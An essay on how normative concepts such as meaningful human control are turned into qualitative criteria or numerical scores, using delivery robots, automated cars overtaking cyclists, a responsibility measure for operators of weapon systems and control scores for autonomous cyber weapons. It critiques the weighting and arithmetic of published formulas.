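# Qualitative and Quantitative Operationalisation of Normative Concepts in AI Ethics and Safety

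## What it means to operationalise a normative concept

A normative concept is a concept of how something ought to be. Laws, technical standards and codes of ethics apply normative concepts such as safety, fairness, accountability and human control to artificial intelligence, but they often leave others to decide what counts as meeting them in a particular system. Operationalising a concept means turning it into criteria or procedures that a person can apply to a case. Some operationalisations produce a number and others a reasoned yes or no, and people who build, audit and regulate AI systems disagree about how much the difference matters.

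A company that runs delivery robots could operationalise the requirement that a person must be able to stop the system as a list of conditions: a named person is on duty, the stop function works, and that person has the authority to use it without asking anyone. The company could instead test the robots and require them to halt within two seconds of the command in 99% of trials. The list is a qualitative operationalisation, which uses conditions, categories or judgements and does not measure an amount. The trial result is quantitative because it is a numerical measure, in which the difference between 99% and 90% is supposed to be meaningful.

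The two procedures can lead to opposite verdicts on the same robots. If the stop command takes forty seconds to reach a robot in a tunnel, the company may satisfy every condition on its list and still fail the trials. If the trials rely on a technician who stands waiting for the signal, the company may pass them even though nobody on the night shift has permission to press the button.

### Operations and meaning

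The vocabulary of operationalisation comes from physics. At Harvard, Percy Bridgman reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, at which all the known gauges broke down, so he had to devise new ways of measuring pressure (*Operationalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009). Such cases led him to the radical conclusion, in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), that any concept means "nothing more than a set of operations". We measure the length of a house by laying a rod along it, end over end, and counting. Nobody can do that with the distance to a star, so astronomers use other operations, and on this view "length" is then, strictly speaking, a different concept.

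Bridgman allowed operations other than measurement. Where a concept is mental, he wrote, the operations are mental too. His example is mathematical continuity, where the operation is to work out whether a given set of magnitudes is continuous, and the answer is yes or no. Simultaneity, which he took from Einstein, also has a yes-or-no test. An observer at the midpoint between two events sees whether the light from both arrives at the same time. Bridgman later spoke of "paper-and-pencil" operations as well, and complained that people wrongly thought he accepted only laboratory ones. By that standard, reading a duty roster to find the named person is as much an operation as timing the robots.

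The physicist Henry Margenau thought Bridgman's doctrine was trivial if paper-and-pencil operations count, and too restrictive if only laboratory procedures do. This is a serious objection to a theory of meaning, but it matters less to someone who has to apply a legal requirement. They can still accept Bridgman's more modest demand that people be able to perform the operations unequivocally. An instruction to "ensure adequate human control" doesn't meet that demand, whether or not anyone attaches a number to it.

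The stronger thesis, that operations exhaust a concept's meaning, did not last. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his famous sentence went too far when taken out of context. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if the method of measurement defines the concept, the method is automatically valid. For example, if "human control" meant nothing beyond the two-second trial, the robots that the night shift is not allowed to stop would be under human control by definition.

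Psychologists took up operationalism more enthusiastically than physicists did, but in a milder form. Edward Tolman, in his work on rats, treated hunger as the time since the last feeding, without denying that hunger is a feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Uljana Feest's reading of this history, in which such definitions fix the use of a concept partially and for the time being. The robot company's two procedures are operationalisations in that sense. Bridgman's caution about names still applies to them. He thought it reasonable to keep one name for two procedures if their results agree wherever both can be used, so somebody has to check that the company's procedures do agree.

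### From a concept to a score

Political scientists faced the same difficulty with democracy. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) distinguished four levels between an idea and a finding. The background concept is the full range of meanings that people attach to a word. A researcher uses it to form a systematised concept, usually an explicit definition. The researcher then develops indicators for "scoring/classifying cases", a step Adcock and Collier call operationalisation. Applying the indicators yields the scores. Adcock and Collier count the results of qualitative classification as scores, just as they do numerical results.

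For the delivery robots, the background concept is human control in all its senses, and the systematised concept might be that an identified person can halt any robot whenever it is running. The list and the trials are both indicators of this systematised concept. "Third condition not met" and "98.6%" are both scores, and neither is closer to the concept merely because it is expressed in words or numbers. Findings at a lower level can also prompt revisions at a higher one. When the company discovers that its robots passed the trials while the night shift had no authority to stop them, it can add an indicator or revise its definition to include authority.

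Adcock and Collier also distinguish disputes about whether a score captures the systematised concept from disputes about whether that concept was the right choice. Jacobs and Wallach brought this distinction into computer science in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argue that researchers who seem to disagree about mathematical definitions of fairness are often disagreeing about what fairness is, which is a debate about values, and that the mathematics makes this debate less accessible to the people it affects.

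Construct validity and reliability recur throughout this literature as terms for the quality of a score. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure or classification captures the concept it is meant to capture. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent assessments of the same case give the same result. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies Adcock and Collier's levels to language models that grade other models' text, and connects validity with systematic error and reliability with random error.

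Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the difference with a person's height. Each reading is ĥₙ = h + εₙ, where h is the true height and εₙ is the error of the nth reading. With an unbiased ruler, the errors scatter around zero, so the average of many readings approaches h. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their heights, men by more, so the average stays too high however many reports one collects. Similarly, trials with a waiting technician may give nearly the same result every time and still overstate how quickly the robots would stop on an ordinary night.

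Some methodologists say an unreliable score can be valid if it is right on average, while others treat reliability as a precondition of validity. For a safety requirement, the second view seems more practical because an auditor usually assesses a system once and cannot average over many audits.

### From a value to a requirement

Designers start with a value and need to work out what to build. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) divides this task into conceptualisation, which clarifies what a value means largely without regard to context, and specification, which translates it into norms and design requirements for one context. His example of a health app shows how the requirements depend on the conceptualisation. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously and delete it after some time. If privacy means control over one's information,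 the app needs a database that records users' choices and an interface where they can revise them. If privacy means contextual integrity, medical data may properly reach one's doctor but not one's employer, and the designers have to establish such norms beforehand and build them in. The differences between these designs are qualitative, although programming the deletion rule will require replacing "after some time" with a number of days.

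Van de Poel arranges the results of specification in a values hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) summarises his best-known example, housing for hens, where the value is animal welfare. One norm is that laying nests should be present, which a builder can follow and an inspector can check more or less as it stands. Another is that a hen should have enough living space, which the designers turned into numerical requirements of at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area.

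Nobody can deduce the figure of 450 from the idea of welfare. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020), which applies the hierarchy to AI systems, repeats Van de Poel's point that its levels cannot be deduced from one another. Each requirement is meant to serve the norm above it, and people have to argue that it does so well. Someone at the Delft lecture asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel answered that the question is morally important but that his approach does not cover it. A hierarchy can therefore end in an exact figure while its starting point remains open to challenge.

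Specification and operationalisation overlap, but a requirement can be quite specific without indicating how to check it. Anyone with a tape measure can apply the 450 cm² rule, whereas the requirement that "the person on duty must understand the robots' limits" includes no test of that understanding.

### Meaningful human control

That last requirement is close to one half of meaningful human control, the most developed theory of human control over machines. Meaningful human control requires that people stay in control of an automated system, and responsible for it, even when they do not operate it directly. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, traces the phrase to the political debate about autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 was using it in 2013. The fear was that a person might be part of the chain of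 decisions but have no real influence on whom the weapon attacks.

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. An automated car that takes its passenger to the right address but ignores the speed limit outside a school fails this condition, because it responds to the passenger's reasons but not to those of the town that set the limit. Under the tracing condition, the system's behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who both understands the system and grasps their own responsibility for it. A car can fail this condition even when everyone involved can be identified. For example, its engineers may understand its limits while its terms and conditions assign responsibility to a driver who overestimates it.

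Tracing is related to accountability but distinct from it. Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. An engineer may understand a system thoroughly and feel responsible for it even though nobody can demand an explanation from her. A company may answer to a regulator for a system that none of its staff understands.

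Calvert's survey includes quite different attempts to operationalise human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote if-then rules for weapons. Noel Sharkey graded weapons on five levels, from full human control to full autonomy. Calvert and his colleagues devised a score for the tracing condition in automated driving.

### What arithmetic a score allows

Rules, grades and scores can all be recorded as numerals, but the same arithmetic does not make sense for all of them. The standard account of the differences grew out of a dispute over whether anyone could measure human sensation. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider the question in 1932, and its members were still divided when they delivered their final report in 1940. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946), a psychologist whose loudness scale the committee had argued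 over, proposed that the dispute was really about the meaning of "measurement". He defined it broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and sorted the resulting scales into four types.

| Scale | What one must be able to establish | Changes that lose no information | Statistics it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two cases belong to the same class | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Counts, most common class | Stop function present or absent |
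| Ordinal | Which of two cases has more | Any change that preserves order | Median, percentiles | Mohs scale of mineral hardness |
| Interval | Whether two differences are equal | x′ = ax + b, with a positive | Mean, standard deviation | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Whether two ratios are equal | x′ = ax, with a positive | Coefficient of variation | Stopping time in seconds |

Each scale also permits the operations allowed by the scales above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C, because Celsius is an interval scale and its zero is arbitrary. It also describes the absolute scale, which Stevens added later for counts and probabilities and which has a fixed unit. The share of trials in which the robots stopped is on an absolute scale.

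Ordinal scales cause the most trouble. Suppose three assessors rate human control over two systems from 0 to 5, giving system A the grades 1, 4 and 4 and system B the grades 2, 3 and 3. A has the higher mean, 3.0 against about 2.7. But only the order of the grades is meaningful, so relabelling 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 0, 1, 6, 7, 8, 9 loses no information. A now averages about 5.7 and B about 6.7, which reverses the ranking. A has the higher median under both labellings. Stevens knew that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal data, and he saw no point in banning a practice that often led to fruitful results, but he advised caution about the conclusions.

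The physicist Norman Campbell, a member of the committee, did not accept Stevens's scheme, holding that classifying and ordering were not enough to count as measurement. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using Stevens's terms as a guide for statistical software, arguing that this neither deals with the classical criticisms nor takes account of later developments in data analysis. The distinctions still help define "quantitative". Stevens remarked that a scale becomes quantitative in the ordinary sense only at the interval level, where differences between values are meaningful. A 0-to-5 grade does not reach that level, even though it is expressed as a number.

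An indicator may have a ratio scale even if the concept it measures does not. Stopping time, used as an indicator of human control over a robot, is on a ratio scale, so a robot that halts in one second stops twice as fast as one that needs two. It does not follow that people have twice as much control over the faster robot. That conclusion requires a separate argument that control has the same structure as stopping time.

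### Exact rules without numbers

A formal rule is one whose verdict follows from its terms in a fixed way. It need not mention any amount, so it need not be quantitative, although people sometimes use the two words interchangeably. The rules that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose for weapons have an "if" part, which covers what the mission is, where the system will operate and how it will perform its task, and a "then" part, which states what a human must do. Under one such rule, if the weapon can select people as targets and operates where civilians are present, then a human might have to approve each attack. A computer can evaluate this rule, which contains nothing to measure, and readers who agree on the facts must reach the same verdict. Applying the rule still requires judgement, since somebody has to decide whether civilians are present.

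A criterion can also be numerical without being formal. If an assessor writes "human control: 7 out of 10" after a day on site, with no stated procedure, nobody else could reproduce the score. Many practical criteria combine quantitative and qualitative elements. The two-second trial starts with a measured time and ends in a pass or fail once the company applies its 99% threshold. With the list of conditions, people may be tempted to do the reverse and turn qualitative findings into a number by reporting that the robots meet two conditions out of three. That count does not represent 67% of the ability to stop a robot, because a named employee who is not allowed to press a working button cannot use it to stop the robot.

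### Claims about numbers, and what people use them for

Arguments about quantification often run together claims that need different evidence. The strongest claim, that a concept becomes applicable only once someone has attached a measure to it, is false. The rule about laying nests and an if-then rule for weapons are both counterexamples. It is more plausible that particular tasks require numbers. Van de Poel describes several ways of handling a conflict between values. Some of them, such as cost-benefit analysis, require the designer to put the values on a common scale, but respecifying the values until the requirements no longer clash does not.

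The claim that numbers are useful needs evidence that people build or judge better with a figure than with the words it replaced. A builder told to give a hen "enough living space" must guess how much that is. Specifying 450 cm² removes the guesswork, whether or not that is the right amount for the hen.

The complaint that numbers mislead is a separate one. It concerns particular numbers in particular uses, and does not automatically support the qualitative alternative. A roster with a name on it can mislead an inspector as much as a trial with flattering results. The same figure can also be useful to one audience and misleading to another. Two seconds may be the figure the engineer who designs the brakes needs, but it may give the public the wrong idea of who is in charge of the robots.

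That last case depends on who is using the figure and when. In design, people use a criterion to decide what to build. The engineers divide the two seconds between the network, the software and the brakes. In assessment, people use a criterion to decide what evidence to collect about a system that already exists. An assessor applying the two-second limit faces questions the engineers did not. She has to decide how many trials to run, who presses the button, at what hour, and whether that person knows a test is under way. If the trials are independent and every one succeeds, she needs 299 of them to reject, at the usual 5% level, the possibility that the true success rate is below 99%.

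The condition about authority, by contrast, is easier to assess than to build in. It depends on how the company that buys the robot organises its shifts, which the robot's designers can hardly control but an assessor visiting the company can ask about. Participants at the Delft lecture raised the more general problem that design breaks requirements down to components, but only the whole system in use shows whether a value has been realised. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute, Van de Poel first answered that his account of specification would probably still apply to such larger systems, and that assessing them might be harder.

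## The case for quantification, and formulas for human control

An automated car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. It can stay behind, squeeze past within its own lane, or cross the centre line to leave the cyclist more room. Everyone involved may agree that the car should be safe, lawful and reasonably quick, but its designers still have to decide how wide a gap it should leave and how long it should wait. The path-planning software needs both values several times a second. Researchers who want to quantify human control often start from problems like this, where designers accept the principle but must choose among many slightly different behaviours.

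### What designers gain from numbers

If every possible path has a score, software can search for the highest-scoring one. Designers can then change a setting slightly, rerun the search and see what changes. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) write that quantitative approaches allow this kind of fine-tuning and give designers more flexibility. They write that a qualitative evaluation is easier to construct but gives only an indication of how a system performs.

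Numbers also make trade-offs explicit. A car will strike some balance between safety and efficiency even if its specification says only to "balance safety and efficiency". If the designer instead writes that ten centimetres of extra clearance are worth one second of delay, a cycling organisation has a specific claim to dispute. Scores on a common scale also let a buyer compare two designs. If everyone knows the pass mark before the tests begin, a developer cannot decide afterwards that the result was good enough. Proposals for numerical risk thresholds for the most capable AI models rest partly on the same reasoning, as does the hope that numbers will limit officials' discretion.

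In the doctoral thesis *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Delft University of Technology), Suryana (2026) makes the stronger claim that designing a vehicle to respond to human reasons requires ways to identify the people concerned and to quantify their reasons. Santoni de Sio and colleagues are more cautious. They want to make the requirements of meaningful human control as measurable as possible, but they expect notions such as responsibility to keep a qualitative element.

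### Kelvin and the quantitative imperative

The belief that real understanding needs numbers is much older than AI. Its best-known statement comes from the physicist Lord Kelvin, who told the Institution of Civil Engineers in 1883 that knowledge one cannot express in numbers is "of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind". He was speaking about electrical units, and this was sound advice for engineers who bought and laid telegraph cable, because they had to agree on what an ohm was.

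The psychologist Joel Michell calls the general form of this belief, that studying something scientifically requires measuring it, the quantitative imperative. In *The Quantitative Imperative* (2003), he traced it to the Pythagorean idea that the world is fundamentally numerical, and rejected the common view that it came from positivism. Michell does not object to measurement itself, but he argues that people who accept the imperative skip the empirical question of whether the attribute they want to measure has a quantitative structure. Length has one, since the total length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their lengths. Psychologists, Michell argued, mostly assumed that mental attributes were like length, and Stevens's broad definition of measurement made the assumption easy to overlook.

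A similar assumption appears in engineering work on human control. Calvert and Mecacci (2020) write in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving* that technical operationalisation "requires some form of quantification of the considered values". They then provide what they describe as a first quantifiable operationalisation of meaningful human control for traffic.

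### A formula for overtaking a cyclist

Calvert and Mecacci treat meaningful human control (MHC) as a quantity without a unit and build it up from four parts:

MHC = Tracking + Tracing

Tracking = Safety + Duration

Tracing = Knowledge × Capacity

Safety stands for the general human reason not to cause an accident or make anyone feel unsafe. Duration stands for the occupant's reason to arrive soon. It falls as the car takes longer to pass the cyclist (weighted at 80%) and as the car's speed departs from the speed the occupant wants. Knowledge starts at 0.4 and rises towards 1 as the car meets more cyclists. Capacity depends on how earlier attempts went, and with the values Calvert and Mecacci chose, its formula reduces to the share of past overtakings in which nothing went wrong.

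They tested the formula in a simulation of 200 encounters. In each one, the car has up to 60 seconds to pass a cyclist who rides at 4 metres per second and weaves from side to side, partly at random. The car's preferred speed is 12 metres per second. After subtracting the widths of the car and the cyclist, the lane has 1.2 metres to spare. Ten times a second the software looks for the combination of speed and sideways distance that gives the highest tracking score, and it starts to overtake when

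2 × Knowledge × Capacity × Safety > Duration.

The 2 balances the terms and, according to Calvert and Mecacci, has no physical meaning. Waiting lowers the right-hand side, so a car that has been stuck for a while passes more readily. Once it starts passing, it continues whatever the cyclist does. If the cyclist swerves into its path, the software records a bad experience and adds a centimetre to the distance it aims for in later encounters.

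Over successive encounters, bad experiences became rarer, the car passed sooner and the MHC score rose. In their discussion, Calvert and Mecacci write that travel time increased and that this helped raise the score, which contradicts both their results and their formula. They did not compare their method with any other because they thought such a comparison would not be valid, so the simulation does not show whether this car treats cyclists better than one that always keeps the same distance.

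Part of the rise in the score was guaranteed, because knowledge grows with every encounter, good or bad. If one in ten overtaking manoeuvres goes wrong throughout the simulation, tracing starts at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and climbs towards 0.9, although the car becomes no safer. Growing knowledge also changes when the car overtakes. If duration is 0.4 and the product of knowledge and capacity is 0.4, the safety score has to exceed 0.5 before the car moves out. When the product reaches 0.8, a safety score just above 0.25 is enough. That may be reasonable for an experienced driver who can judge a small gap, but this model measures experience only by counting encounters.

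A more serious difficulty is that tracing is about what people understand, but the tracing score measures only the car's own record with cyclists. Calvert and Mecacci assume that drivers or designers are aware of their role, and drop that part from the equation. The score could therefore rise without any change in what the people responsible for the car understand.

The safety term has a problem of a different kind. With the values for this case, the printed formula is

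Safety = [log(c/v) + log(m/v)] / 5,

where c is the gap to the cyclist in metres, m is the distance to the centre line and v is the car's speed in metres per second. Calvert and Mecacci set any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. But neither distance can be much more than 1.2 metres. At 12 metres per second, both fractions are about 0.1 or less, both logarithms are negative, and safety is 0. The left-hand side of the overtaking rule is then 0 as well, so the car would spend the full minute behind the cyclist, every time. Slowing down does not help, because the car would have to go slower than the cyclist before the formula gave a positive result. Since the simulated car did overtake, the simulation must have used a different formula, or different values or units, from those in the article.

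This error is a reason to state claims exactly. Calvert and Mecacci gave a formula, so a reader can check it with a calculator and identify the line to correct. If they had said only that safety falls as gaps narrow and speeds rise, nobody could have found anything wrong.

Calvert and Mecacci acknowledge that they left out social norms, moral standards and the law because these were too complex to model. They call their choice to add tracking and tracing with equal weights arbitrary, and know of no evidence for or against it. They write that a general quantitative version of the concept is "challenging, if not impossible", since it would have to cover the entire world of human values and reasons. They suggest the more modest aim of establishing whether one person is more aware of their moral role than another, or whether control has increased or decreased since an earlier moment. Such judgements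 only rank cases, and adding or multiplying the results requires more information than a ranking provides.

### Adding or multiplying

Whether a formula adds or multiplies the tracking and tracing scores can decide which of two systems scores higher. Suppose system A has 1.6 for tracking and 0.2 for tracing, because it responds well to people's reasons but hardly anyone understands it. System B has 0.9 for tracking and 0.8 for tracing. System A scores higher if the two are added (1.8 to 1.7), but system B scores higher if they are multiplied (0.72 to 0.32).

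| Way of combining the scores | System A | System B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add them as they stand | 1.8 | 1.7 | A |
| Halve tracking, then add | 1.0 | 1.25 | B |
| Multiply them | 0.32 | 0.72 | B |
| Halve tracking, then take the lower score | 0.2 | 0.45 | B |

Tracking is halved because it is the sum of two parts and can reach 2, whereas tracing cannot exceed 1. The weights in Calvert and Mecacci's formula are equal, as they say, but tracking has twice the range. Putting both conditions on a scale from 0 to 1 is enough to reverse the ranking.

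Calvert and Mecacci give a reason for multiplying knowledge by capacity. A driver who cannot move or give instructions gains nothing from knowing how to drive, so if either factor is zero, the result should be zero too. The same argument applies to tracking and tracing, since meaningful human control requires both. If the two scores are added, a system with perfect tracking and no tracing scores 2.0, higher than both A and B. Yet nobody understands that system well enough to answer for it, which is the situation the theory was meant to prevent.

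Multiplication fits the theory better, but it requires an assumption about where zero lies on each scale. Halving a scale can change which of two sums is larger, as the second row of the table shows. It does not change which of two products is larger, but moving the zero can. If a designer raised the base level of tracing so that both systems gained 0.6, A would score 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 and B would score 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, putting A ahead again. Calvert and Mecacci's base level of 0.4 for knowledge is a choice of this kind.

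How the scores are combined doesn't matter when one system is better on both tracking and tracing. Any sensible method puts a system with 1.7 and 0.5 above system A, and so would an assessor who had only ranked the two systems on each condition. People need weights when one system does better on tracking and the other on tracing, but Calvert and Mecacci offer no evidence for choosing those weights.

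### Scores for each person's reasons

Suryana scores the car's behaviour in the same traffic situation from the viewpoints of three people: a policymaker who wants cars to obey the lane rules, a cyclist who wants to be safe and comfortable, and a driver who wants to make progress. Each score is between 0 and 1. It stays at 1 until the car passes some limit, and then decays exponentially. The driver, for example, accepts up to ten seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. After a longer time of t seconds, the driver's score is e^(−0.2(t − 10)). The cyclist's score falls when the car comes closer than 8 metres, and falls further if it stays that close for more than five seconds.

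In the first of two designs, Suryana requires each score to stay at or above 0.7 instead of adding the scores together, so a high score for the driver cannot make up for a low one for the cyclist. When a score drops below 0.7, supervisory software makes the path planner search for another route. In simulation, a car without this supervisor followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the driver's score triggered a search for a new path after 11.5 seconds. The car then crossed briefly into the oncoming lane, overtook the cyclist, and arrived after 18 seconds.

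Suryana uses no weights in the supervisor, and so doesn't have to say how much one person's reasons count against another's, but the design still depends on unexplained constants. The time and distance limits draw on studies of cyclists and drivers, but the decay constant is 0.2 for all three people, and Suryana describes it as adjustable. The policymaker's score is e^(−0.2x) when the car is x metres over the centre line, so, oddly, a car 1.7 metres over still scores 0.71 and passes. With a constant of 0.4, the car would fail beyond about 0.9 metres.

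The supervisor can also detect that the driver's patience has run out, but it cannot decide whether that justifies breaking a lane rule. It leaves that decision, the hardest part, to the planner. Suryana's second design addresses this by comparing four candidate paths: a close pass, a medium pass, a wide pass, and staying behind the cyclist. This design does combine the three people's scores in a weighted sum.

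With equal weights, the close pass wins and staying behind comes last. Suryana's own interviews suggest that equal weights are not a neutral choice. Eighteen experts on automated vehicles explained what a car should consider in situations like this one, and the principle Suryana derived from their answers puts the safety of vulnerable road users above everything else. The principle still counts lane rules, but a car may sometimes break them for safety. Someone who accepted it would be unlikely to prefer the path that leaves the cyclist the least room. Suryana also found that small changes in the weights could change which path wins, and concluded that designers need to be open about their priorities.

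Suryana added a balance function to stop designers from neglecting anyone. It is highest when the three weights are equal and falls to zero if any person's weight is zero. However, it depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four paths by the same factor. For a given set of weights, it therefore doesn't change which path wins, unless someone's weight is zero, in which case all four paths score zero and none wins. Designers can use it to assess their choice of weights, but it does not protect the cyclist.

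### A person's share in the outcome

Information theory offers a way to quantify human involvement without choosing any weights. In Douer and Meyer (2018), *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, the question is how much of what a system does depends on the person and cannot be predicted from the machine. The measure is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

Z is the action that the person and machine finally take. Y is everything the machine has sensed, inferred and recommended. H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, defined as −Σ p log₂ p over the possible outcomes. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has none. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the final action that remains once Y is known. Douer and Meyer assume that the system has no internal random noise, so any remaining uncertainty must come from the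 person.

Suppose a machine recommends "yes" in half of all cases, and the person follows its recommendation 90% of the time, whether it is "yes" or "no". The final answer is then also "yes" half the time, so H(Z) is 1. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47. Dividing this by H(Z) gives the person a responsibility of 0.47, which may seem high for someone who disagrees in one case out of ten. If the person disagreed in one case out of a hundred, it would be 0.08.

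Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies detected objects as targets or non-targets. The operator sees the machine's classification, has some separate information, and always makes the final decision. In their main example, one object in five is a real target, and the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's responsibility drops below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, responsibility is close to zero. Responsibility is this low because a rational operator in that position nearly always follows the machine's classification.

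A checklist would correctly record that a human is present, informed and authorised to refuse, even when that person will make almost no difference to the outcome. Douer and Meyer can use a number to show a designer this in advance, and to show roughly how superior the machine has to be before it happens. They argue that demands to keep a human "in the loop" can therefore mislead, and can leave operators legally liable for outcomes they contributed very little to.

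As a measure of good control, however, the ratio gives strange results. Someone who ignores the machine in the example above and tosses a coin gets the maximum score of 1. Someone who carefully checks every recommendation during a period when all of them happen to be right gets 0. So does someone who reverses every recommendation, since the final action is then perfectly predictable from the machine's output. A designer trying to maximise the score could give the operator a worse machine, or one whose priorities the operator does not share. In one of Douer and Meyer's cases, the machine is three times as good as the operator, and large differences in how readily the two call something a target raise the operator's responsibility from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

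Douer and Meyer present the ratio as a measure of causal responsibility, not a complete account of human control. Their premise is that control cannot be meaningful unless the person has some causal responsibility. This premise is disputable. Santoni de Sio and colleagues allow for control by people who do not operate the system, such as the engineers who designed it or the authority that wrote the traffic rules, and an operator's share in each decision does not measure the control these people have.

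The model also has technical limits. It assumes that human and machine behaviour is stable over time, so it does not suit an operator who is still learning. It also leaves out time pressure, so it gives the same score to an operator who has to authorise each attack and one who has to cancel it before it goes ahead, although the second may have only a few seconds. Douer and Meyer say they want to add such effects later, and advise caution with the computed values where the assumptions fail.

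### Counts, weights and a pass mark

Counting is another way to avoid an explicit choice of weights. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, counted what a newly licensed European driver must be able to do at each level of automation. For manual driving, they listed 128 skills, 254 rules and 65 kinds of behaviour for unfamiliar situations. When the car controls both steering and speed but the driver still has to supervise it, the figures are 114, 250 and 81. This suggests that partial automation requires slightly less routine skill and more ability to cope with the unexpected. But every item counts equally, even though the skills range from checking the tyre pressure to steering. The totals also depend on how finely the researchers divided the list, so merging would have counted three times if they had split it into three skills.

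A more recent control score states its weights openly. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, are concerned with programs that states use to attack computer systems and that select their own targets without a person approving each attack. They give each program a score from 0 to 1 on five questions about the state that deploys it:

| Dimension | Question | Weight |
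|---|---|---|
| Understand | How well does the state know how the program behaves? | 0.25 |
| Predict | Can it foresee which targets the program will select? | 0.25 |
| Override | Can it stop the program while it is running? | 0.30 |
| Time | How long does it have before an action becomes irreversible? | 0.10 |
| Audit | Can outsiders review what the program did? | 0.10 |

Override has the largest weight because the EU's AI Act and the International Committee of the Red Cross both stress the ability to stop a system. That is a reason to think override is important, but it does not explain why its weight is 0.30 rather than 0.40. Nayak and colleagues looked for published research in which experts had weighted these dimensions and found none. They describe their weights as a design choice and outline a panel of 8 to 15 experts that could supply better ones, but they have not convened it.

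Nayak and colleagues derive the pass mark from two rules of the law of war. The rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians, and the rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain. They imagine a system that only just complies with both. If there is an 85% chance that the most civilian-looking target is civilian, this system needs 0.85 on four of the dimensions. On override it needs 1 − 1/15, or about 0.93, where 15 is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. They acknowledge that no court has adopted that ratio. The pass mark is the weighted total, 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × (1 − 1/15) = 0.875.

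Nayak and colleagues then show how a system that should fail can pass. A system that scores 0.60 on override and perfectly on every other dimension reaches 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.18 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.88. Its other scores lift it above the pass mark even though the state may be unable to stop it. Nayak and colleagues therefore require assessors to check each dimension as well as the total.

That requirement makes the total almost redundant, because any system that meets all five minimums also reaches the pass mark. The two tests can give different results even for the example that Nayak and colleagues constructed to show that compliance is possible, an imaginary, well-regulated defensive program. Its total is 0.91, and by the total alone it passes if the chance that its most doubtful target is civilian is at most 90%. But it scores only 0.85 on predictability, so under the separate checks that chance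 can be at most 85%.

The difference could have legal consequences. Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty clause under which a state is responsible for the harm its program causes unless it can show both that the program's total exceeded the pass mark when the state deployed it and that the harm came from an action outside the program's set limits. Because the clause mentions only the total, a state whose program scored 0.60 on override could meet the first condition thanks to weights that nobody has justified.

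Nayak and colleagues' main empirical finding is that all eleven known cyber operations they scored fail under any set of weights, because each falls below the borderline system on all five dimensions. The operations include the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges (0.44) and the NotPetya attack of 2017 (0.23). The result for their positive example, an imaginary defensive program, is much more fragile. When three separate copies of a language model applied the same scoring guide, they agreed closely but gave the program between 0.80 and 0.82, which is a fail. Nayak and colleagues accept that whether any real system could pass remains an open question.

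### Which tasks need a number

This work gives reasonable support to the claim that quantification helps engineers. A planner that must choose among hundreds of paths needs some way to compare them, and a score is a convenient one. Douer and Meyer found a relationship between machine quality and human influence that would be hard to see without calculation. Exact formulas also make mistakes easier to find, including mistakes in the formulas.

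Suryana's claim that responsive design requires quantified reasons is harder to defend, because the first design in the thesis can be turned into a counterexample. Its software uses the driver's score only to check whether it has fallen below 0.7, which, given the formula, happens once the car has spent about 11.8 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. An engineer could replace the exponential function with a rule to look for another path after 11.8 seconds of close following, and the car would behave in the same way. The rule specifies a time and a distance but does not quantify how far the car satisfies the driver's reasons. The policymaker's score similarly reduces to a distance from the centre line. Only the cyclist's score, which multiplies a component for distance by one for time, could not be replaced by a single limit.

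The principle that Suryana drew from the expert interviews also supports a design without weights. Software could first discard every path that endangers the cyclist, then keep only those that stay in lane, where this is practical, and then take the quickest. Somebody would still have to choose the distance that counts as dangerous, but not how much of the cyclist's safety a minute of the driver's time is worth.

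Calvert and Mecacci did not test their formula against any alternative, and Suryana compared the supervised car with one that had no supervisor, so neither study shows that a score works better than a simple rule of this kind. The case for quantification is even weaker for assessment. In Suryana's driving-simulator experiments, recorded driving data captured some aspects of tracking, but the researchers could not infer tracing from behaviour alone. They also had to question drivers to find out whether they understood the car and accepted responsibility for it.

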